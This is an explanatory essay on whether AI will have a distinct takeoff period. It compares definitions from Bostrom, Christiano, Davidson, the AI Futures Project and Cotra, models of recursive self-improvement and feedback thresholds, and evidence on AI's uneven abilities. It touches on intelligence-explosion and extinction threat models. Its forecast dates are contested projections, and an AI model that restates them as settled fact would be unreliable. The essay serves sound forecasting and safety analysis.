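# Whether AI will have a distinct takeoff period, and what uneven abilities change

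## What takeoff means and where it would begin and end

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Forecasters have argued for years about how long a takeoff would last. They also disagree about where it would start and end, and any estimate of its length depends on those points. Some doubt that there will be a takeoff at all.

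The usual starting point for takeoff is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, describes an AGI as a program whose intelligence applies to about as wide a range of domains as a human's, unlike one that only plays board games or drives cars. Most people who use the term also require at least human-level competence, though some have applied it to Gato, a single model that can solve many tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prefer to define AGI economically, as systems that can do most of the work people pay for, in many domains, at least as well as people do. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their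 median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most accounts place recursive self-improvement between AGI and superintelligence, with AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. In Scott Alexander's example on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating the next AI, and a more advanced one 5% or 50%. An AGI, which by definition can do anything humans do, could do all of it, and millions of copies would cost far less than training millions of employees.

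Forecasters call the handover of this work AI research automation. If progress then keeps accelerating while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes this from an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. *AI 2027*, the scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025, puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 and the industrial explosion over the next two years, as he explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

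### Timing, speed, continuity, separateness

Arguments about takeoff often run four questions together, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

Most of the publicity about takeoff concerns when it will come. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below one half and complains that people who compare such dates often have different events in mind. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people giving these warnings as a small circle, many of whose premises remain in dispute.

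Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder AGI in mind. Their definition makes takeoff start earlier but end at the same time, so it looks longer than it would on a stricter definition. Subtracting one forecaster's median dates can also misstate the length of takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for fully automated coding and for AI that matches top experts everywhere were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The two can differ because both date distributions have long tails of late dates.

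Continuous progress has no jumps, but it can still be very fast. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten, the face of Mount Everest is continuous but very steep. The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff obscure this. In a "slow" takeoff, early AIs speed up research a little, later ones speed it up more, and progress accelerates throughout. In a "fast" takeoff, a single insight lifts AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. Alexander notes that on the same axes, the "slow" curve lies above the "fast" one, because weaker AIs have been accelerating research all along.

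Growth in AI ability can accelerate enormously without having a point at which a separate takeoff phase begins. Suppose some measure of ability doubles in sixteen months, then in eight, four, two and one. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so no month stands out as the start of takeoff. The series does have an end, because the doubling times add up to thirty-two months if the pattern continues, and some limit must stop the growth by then. Growth with a constant doubling time has neither a beginning nor an end of this sort. If ability instead doubles every year until 2029 and every month from then on, the start of takeoff is visible on the graph, even though this curve is continuous like the other two.

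### The rival markers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic definition of takeoff as the interval from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, summarises his three classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). It also notes that the criteria for deciding whether takeoff has occurred are "generally ambiguous". Cotra makes the same complaint about the start and end points, calling AGI and superintelligence "very slippery".

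Human level could mean the level of an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. AI abilities are also jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so a system may pass human level in mathematics years before it does in managing a project. Superintelligence could mean outdoing each person separately or all of humanity working together. The human standard can also rise, since an engineer with AI assistance does more than an engineer did in 2014. Someone who starts the takeoff at the lowest reading of human level and ends it at the highest reading of superintelligence can find that it took ten years, while someone else looking at the same events finds that it took six months.

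In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined slow takeoff by economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff includes several years of unprecedented growth in the world economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone built the powerful one, and that the slightly worse version would already change a great deal.

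*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how fine the line between slow and fast can be. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then grows from 2 units to 4 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little growth in human output completes that doubling, so this takeoff only just counts as slow.

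If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins sooner, when AI output is only half of human output, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total grew by only about half in the four years before that doubling began, so this takeoff is fast. Both curves are smooth, and they get different labels only because AI output grows at different rates. The dividing line is at about a tripling per year.

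Christiano's test sorts possible histories into two kinds but doesn't give takeoff a length in years. The result depends as much on how AI is used as on what it can do, because an AI that its owners don't use adds nothing to output. More recently, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) forecast that AI's abilities would improve much faster within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. That forecast is about ability, so it leaves open which doubling of output would come first.

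Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set out to measure ability alone. His takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do 100% of them. AI counts as able to do a task if it is capable enough in principle, whether or not anyone has adapted it to the job. Davidson describes takeoff by its distance and speed, and measures the distance in effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

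Davidson estimates that going from 20% to 100% takes between one and nine factors of ten in effective compute, with most weight around four. Four factors of ten would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold each year, or two years if help from AI raised that growth to a hundredfold. Astral Codex Ten reports his central estimate as about three years, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year. By Bostrom's definition, takeoff in this forecast lasts at most a year, because Davidson's three years all come before AI reaches human level across the board.

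The 100% endpoint has a clear meaning, but the 20% starting point was chosen for convenience. Nobody has found a reason why AI progress should change character at 20% rather than at 10% or 40%. The list of tasks also needs a date, because machines long ago passed 20% of the work that people did in 1700, when most of them farmed.

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and uses a sequence of narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines five.

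| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the group makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI project | In today's world, with 5% of the project's computing power, it matches human coders who have no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research and make human researchers obsolete | With 1% of the computing power, its research judgement matches a staff made up of copies of the best researcher |
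| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the project's best researcher by a wide margin | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
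| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those same jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The "twice the lead" rule measures leads in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If *s* is the number of standard deviations a researcher is above the median, the rule for the superintelligent researcher is *s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)). If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. Under this scheme, takeoff runs from automated coder to artificial superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for the length of takeoff was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten.

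These definitions fix some of the faults in Bostrom's. They always compare AI with present-day people, so the human standard doesn't rise as AI tools spread. The group also places its boundaries where the main factor driving progress changes. Until the automated coder arrives, its model tracks the automation of coding. After that, progress depends on research taste (skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results) and on the supply of computing power for those experiments. Once the superhuman researcher arrives, AIs improve themselves without human researchers. The same formulas apply in all three stages, however, so the model has no break at the boundaries. In some simulations, the acceleration fades after AI research is fully automated, and superintelligence is delayed until more hardware is available.

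The AI Futures Project describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The project also said that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestones without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

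In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures takeoff by how fast physical technology improves. Her baseline is the average rate of discovery and improvement over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that rate would happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. To compare views, she supposes that AI reaches this point in 2028.

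On the fast view, a software intelligence explosion then produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. After that, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to do the physical work of AI development, including making hardware. The change is more gradual and shows in physical industry before AI can do all of the science, though it still takes only years. She suspects that most sceptics foresee no takeoff, and expect AI either to speed up research modestly or merely to prevent stagnation.

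Her measure is appealing because it is close to what people fear and hope for. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI could have a lead of two centuries in weapons, while at two years per calendar year its lead would be one year. But the measure is a rate, so someone has to choose a multiple, say ten, to mark where takeoff starts and ends, and that choice would be as conventional as Davidson's 20%.

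### One invented history on each measure

In one hypothetical scenario, AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2027 and all of them at the level of a human professional in 2031. In 2032 its abilities are far beyond human. World output does not double within a single year until 2036, because factories, power stations, permits and customers' habits all take time to change.

| Measure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
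|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years |
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to superintelligence | 2029, if AI takes over all coding then | 2032 | 3 years |
| Yearly doubling of world output | 2036 | Open | Open |

Davidson's takeoff interval ends in 2031, when Bostrom's begins. In 2030, an observer using Davidson's measure would say that takeoff was three quarters over, while one using Bostrom's would say it had not started. By 2034 both would say it had ended, but an economist waiting for output to double in a year would say it had not begun. All three would have the facts right and would disagree only about what counts as takeoff.

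The history doesn't contain enough detail to apply Christiano's test. If output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in the four years from 2032 to 2035, it more than doubles before 2036, and takeoff was slow. If growth in those years is 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, output rises by only a quarter before the yearly doubling, and takeoff was fast. AI gains its abilities on the same dates in both versions, but firms and governments put them to use sooner in the first, so a change in regulation could change the answer. Cotra's yardstick can't be applied either, because the history does not record the pace of physical technology. That pace could rise well before 2031 if machines were already automating the production of hardware, or stay flat until after 2032 if all the early gains were in software.

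Two forecasts of takeoff's length may therefore differ only because they define its start or end differently. "One year" and "four years" are both correct here. A real disagreement would be about what happens, such as whether AI would take one year or ten to go from being able to do all cognitive tasks to having abilities far beyond those of humans.

### Two tests

A takeoff period is distinct only if something in AI progress itself changes at its start and again at its end. Otherwise its boundaries are a convention, like those of middle age. When a block of ice warms over a low flame, its temperature climbs to 0°C, stays there while the ice melts, and then climbs again, so you can find the start and end of melting with a thermometer alone. A lasting change in the growth rate of AI abilities would be a boundary of this kind, and so would the moment when human researchers stop holding back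 the pace, if the pace changed as a result. Crossing the threshold of 20% of tasks would not be one unless something else happened at the same time.

A period can be distinct without being important. It deserves special attention if choices made in it matter more than choices made outside it, even if it has no clear edges. In the invented history, the year from 2031 to 2032 might begin and end sharply but still come too late for planning to do much good, if the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, had already passed in 2030.

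## Arguments for and against a clearly bounded takeoff

The case for a clearly bounded takeoff combines four premises. The first two are that AI comes to do most of the work of AI research, and that its improvements feed back into that research strongly enough to keep accelerating it. Together, these would give takeoff a start. The third is that the range of human ability is narrow, so accelerating AI would cross it quickly and takeoff would be short. The fourth is that some limit stops the acceleration, which would end takeoff.

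### The four premises

AI research is a likely candidate for early automation because it happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know the work well and would gain a great deal by speeding it up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

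Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in July 2026 that coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to choose experiments, notice conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he thought AI had yet to show those abilities. Chan and colleagues do cite some evidence of research judgement, from work in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. But predicting which ideas will succeed is easier than inventing a new architecture, so there is better evidence that AI could automate much of AI research than that it could automate all of it.

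Even if AI research becomes fully automated, the process might have no visible beginning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that weak forms of the feedback loop already exist, such as programs that search for better network designs or help to design chips. If AI's share of the work grows gradually from there, the start of the handover will be hard to date, even though the day when human researchers become unnecessary may be clear.

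Automation also doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The usual measure of this balance is the returns to research effort, *r*, roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

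Suppose AI does all the research and software efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1.5, keeping up the old pace takes only about 1.6 times the old effort, so the doubled workforce speeds up progress. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times the old effort, so progress slows despite the larger workforce. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the weaker of two kinds of returns must exceed one.

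Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on little data. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's feedback, with people still doing part of the work, is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Both results could be right, in which case the feedback would become strong enough at some point before automation was complete.

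The main objection to strong feedback is that AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers, and the supply of computers stays fixed during a software intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Time is another obstacle, since a large training run can take three months or more. Companies could avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but it isn't clear how much progress they could make that way.

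AISafety.info suggests that human intelligence may occupy only a small part of the possible range, just as people occupy a small part of the enormous range of sizes in the universe. If so, AI would pass through the human range quickly. In chess and Go, programs took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger.

Chess also provides evidence on the other side. A program first played in a human tournament in 1967, at the level of a weak amateur, and no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Crossing the human range took thirty years, and it looks quick only if you measure from when programs reached the champion's level. A further difficulty is that general ability consists of many abilities. AI could cross the human range quickly in each one and still take decades to cross it in all of them, if it reached that range at different times for different abilities.

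The safest premise is that some limit will eventually stop the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues list several candidates, including a shortage of good training data, the cost of chips and energy, and the difficulty of evaluating a system that outperforms its evaluators. Most of these would slow progress gradually, producing an S-shaped curve. Such a curve has an exact midpoint, but its start and end are again a matter of choice. On the logistic, the standard S-curve, going from 1% to 99% of the ceiling takes about twice as long as going from 10% to 90%. A government ban on further development could produce a much sharper end.

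### What growth curves can supply

Steady exponential growth has no point that marks the start or end of a takeoff. Feedback can make growth faster than exponential. For example, if the level of AI ability, *A*, rises at a speed of d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.5, then doubling *A* multiplies the speed by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, but only doubles the increase needed for the next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes about 71% (2/2.8) as long as the one before.

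If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The first ten doublings, which make *A* about a thousand times larger, take almost 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula breaks down at about 41 months, when *A* would be infinite. The curve still has no start, because going back in time, the doublings before the 12-month one take 17, 24 and 34 months, and so on without limit.

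The exponent determines how soon the formula breaks down.

| Exponent of *A* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until the formula breaks down, if the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | Never |
| 1 | 100% | Never |
| 1.1 | 93% | About 15 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | About 41 months |
| 2 | 50% | 24 months |

Cunningham and colleagues call an exponent of exactly 1 a knife-edge, because growth dies out below it and accelerates without outside help above it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used similar reasoning in 2008 to argue that an AI's self-improvement should either die out or keep accelerating, since a steady pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

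AI has nevertheless improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for years. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because companies kept adding researchers, chips and money, and growing inputs can keep progress steady even when the feedback is weak. His argument applies once AI's own contribution drives progress. Even then, the exponent may change as ability rises, so growth could accelerate sharply for a while and later slow down. Such a takeoff would start when the exponent rose above one and end when it fell below one again.

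### A threshold in the feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model around such a crossing. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Above one, the epidemic grows, and below one, it dies out. Burtsev's number measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development:

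*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is the recursive gain, which measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, *R* is 0.75 and improvements fade. If better testing raises χ to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 and improvements build on one another.

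Burtsev's scenarios use a scale of ability on which today's AI is at 0 and the limit of the current approach is at 1. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. As ability rises, more of each improvement feeds back into research, but research also gets harder, becoming impossible at 1. He sets the pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Only the gain, *a*, differs between scenarios. The last column follows from his formula.

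| Scenario | *a* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them | Levels of ability at which *R* exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 | None |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | None |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.87 |

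Stronger feedback makes AGI arrive sooner, but it shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence far more. The rapid scenario reaches AGI about five times sooner than the scenario without feedback, and then reaches superintelligence 160 times faster. Two forecasters who differ moderately over the date of AGI could therefore differ enormously over how soon superintelligence follows.

The self-amplifying period does not match the interval from AGI to superintelligence in any of these scenarios. With a gain of 3, it begins and ends before AGI. With a gain of 6 or 15, *R* is already above one on the first day, so the scenario shows when self-amplification ends but not when it begins. The transition in the model depends on how research is organised as well as how able the AI is, so AGI is not a special point in it.

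A graph of AI progress might not show when *R* crosses one either. When *R* is only slightly above one, improvements build on one another slowly, and a company that buys more computers can speed up its progress without changing *R*. The length of a development cycle also limits the pace. If *R* is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research system, its effect can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers work on it.

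Measurements at a single company could also miss when *R* passes one. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.2. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open group of laboratories, each with an *R* below one, goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years.

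The crossing is a better candidate for a boundary than Davidson's 20% of tasks, because AI progress does change there. But the model can't show whether real AI research will have such a period. Burtsev chose the gains to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured those gains directly. Each period ends because he assumes a fixed ceiling, but a scientific breakthrough could raise that ceiling and start another period.

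### Sudden or gradual arrival

The argument that takeoff could surprise people relies on a similar threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to nuclear fission, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The physics stays the same, but the reaction runs away instead of dying out.

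Yudkowsky and Soares base their case that intelligence has thresholds on human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the biggest visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could make a similar leap once some missing ability, perhaps long-term memory, became good enough to work with the rest. They don't claim to know where any threshold lies, and they say their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. Thresholds matter to them because people who wait for visible danger may have little time left once AI crosses one.

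Paul Christiano draws a different lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that evolution selected for reproductive success, so it did little to develop the intelligence needed for technology until that intelligence helped animals reproduce. AI companies work directly on useful abilities and sell each partial success, so he expects very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI.

Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff and Yudkowsky a "fast" one, but both expect extremely rapid progress once AI can do all the work of AI research. They disagree mostly about the years before that. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky thinks a crucial insight could go unnoticed until one project finds it and pulls far ahead. Christiano answers that advances usually take a lot of work and that large rewards attract many people to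 do it. If Christiano is right, takeoff could become very fast without having an identifiable start.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky over whether progress comes in a few large steps, a property now called lumpiness over time. Hanson held that most innovation consists of many small improvements spread over many organisations, so one project would need an unusually large advance to overtake the rest of the world. He allowed that the world as a whole could still change suddenly. Farming and industry had each raised the growth rate of the economy enormously, and he estimated that another change on that scale could cut its doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. His view therefore allows for a distinct takeoff in which no single company overtakes the rest.

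AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps, measuring each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. It found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress each. This is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it appears, because the group had chosen trends likely to contain jumps, so the number doesn't show how common they are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and estimated that about 24% of technologies had a large jump. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. He pointed out that AI relies on no new physics and that the field is about sixty years old, so many of the easy discoveries may already have happened. A jump close to human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in AI's development.

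Many of the jumps were in a single feature rather than in overall usefulness. In the First World War, the German Paris Gun fired shells far higher than anything people had launched before, but it had little military value. Other jumps came from crossing a threshold. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was much faster than the fastest ships, because any plane able to make the crossing was much faster than a ship. Nuclear weapons depended on a threshold in physics. The record shows that jumps happen when a technology has to reach a minimum level before it works, but it can't show whether general intelligence is a technology of that kind.

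The record also has little bearing on the kind of boundary in Burtsev's model, because a thousand small improvements could together raise *R* from 0.9 to 1.1. Hanson's argument counts against a single dramatic invention, but not against a gradual approach to self-sustaining acceleration.

### Doubts about any single boundary

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a threshold in AI's abilities. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use affected world politics at once. With AGI, they argue, people would disagree about whether a given system qualified, and the economic effects would come only after new products, worker training, organisational changes and new laws.

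They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. They note that even the Industrial Revolution brought average annual growth of less than 3%, and that it mattered because the growth lasted so long. They also distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. An AI that could run a medical trial has no power to do so until someone gives it access to patients. On this view, no level of ability is enough by itself to make an AI uncontrollable, because people decide how much authority to give it.

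This is a good argument against using AGI to mark the start of takeoff, and against expecting the economy to change on the day someone announces AGI. It is weaker against a boundary inside AI research, where the developers are also the users and can put a better system to work almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent runaway self-improvement, but they accept that they could be wrong and that progress in AI methods might then speed up without limit. That might cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy adapted slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for self-improvement, and they note that self-improvement could arrive long before or long after AGI.

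Ord takes the possibility of an explosion more seriously, though he thinks it will probably not happen. In the older picture, one program rewrote its own code and soon surpassed its makers. He describes the present version as a gradual loop in which thousands of people and AI systems work together and AI takes over more of the tasks. Even if AI replaced every human research skill, he argues, progress might level off as problems became more complex or research met fundamental limits. The first three premises don't rule this out, because the estimates of *r* come from past research and the returns could fall as AI improves.

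He also doubts that an intelligence explosion in a data centre would quickly lead to explosive growth in the economy. He compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. Running a large company takes knowledge of events that may happen only once a decade, and making more copies of the AI doesn't make those events happen sooner. He thinks the delay between superintelligence and senior-level competence could be from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Takeoff would therefore end at different times in different professions.

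Genewein and colleagues give another reason why AGI may not be a single great step. Progress could come from larger computers, new kinds of AI, groups of AI systems working together and AI-assisted research, all at the same time. They think AI-assisted research could lead to anything from hyperbolic growth to an early fizzle. They therefore suggest a series of transformative changes, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

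Some of those changes could happen without an intelligence explosion. On their cautious estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Ordinary households could then afford work that only a few governments and companies can afford now, even if the best AI systems had stopped improving.

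A series of changes can still have sharp boundaries. In Burtsev's model, each breakthrough that raises the ceiling can set off another burst of self-amplifying progress, which ends as research gets harder again. The mechanism itself would determine when each burst began and ended, but people would have to choose by convention which burst to call the takeoff.

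## Uneven abilities across cognitive domains, and whether they will even out

AI could pass people at every task within a short period only if its weak abilities kept up with its strong ones, and so far they haven't. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Takeoff could have a fairly clear end if the weak abilities catch up together, but it may not if they catch up one by one.

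### Uneven compared with people

Jaggedness is unevenness relative to human abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model with a group of people, task by task. It calls the model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the group's, however uneven that pattern is. Most adults recognise hundreds of faces at a glance but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and a machine with the same mix of abilities would count as smooth. A machine that outdid people by the same margin at everything would also count as smooth.

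People's abilities would look jagged if machines set the standard. A person is much worse at arithmetic than a computer from the 1990s, and much better at understanding a photograph. Coey (2026) notes in *On Jaggedness* that people are also jagged relative to one another, but he worries that AI may be jagged in an alien way that human institutions aren't built to handle. Exams and job interviews work because a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar ones. Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that this inference fails for AI.

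Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example of uneven abilities in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of late 2024 correctly answered about half the questions on GPQA, a PhD-level science test. But they struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, which people would assume any doctoral student could do.

### The consulting experiment

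The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper on an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. Co-author Ethan Mollick and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularized it. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and those it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides.

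The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's staff at their level. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

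On the product tasks, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. AI made them less accurate on the business case, where 84.5% of consultants without it reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Some consultants presumably accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4 that they would have avoided on their own.

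Professionals who use AI at work can therefore misjudge where the frontier lies. The experiment doesn't show how many tasks lie outside the frontier, because the researchers designed the business case so that one particular model would fail. It also measured people working with AI, whereas later researchers have mostly used "jagged" to describe the abilities of the AI alone.

### How to measure a profile

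In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

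| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points in the first four domains but only 21 of the 60 in the rest. Scores in three domains didn't improve between the two models. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

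Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could retain what it learned from experience, such as a conversation from the day before. Users work around this by putting everything relevant into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

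*A Definition of AGI* gives every domain equal weight in the total to reward breadth, but says other weights could be reasonable. If the first four domains had 80% of the weight, GPT-5 would score 79%. The paper also warns that a model with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would still be seriously impaired, so it recommends publishing the whole profile. Another weakness is that the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult, so it measures how far a model falls below that level but not how far it rises above it. GPT-5's ten points for mathematics, for example, don't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than that adult.

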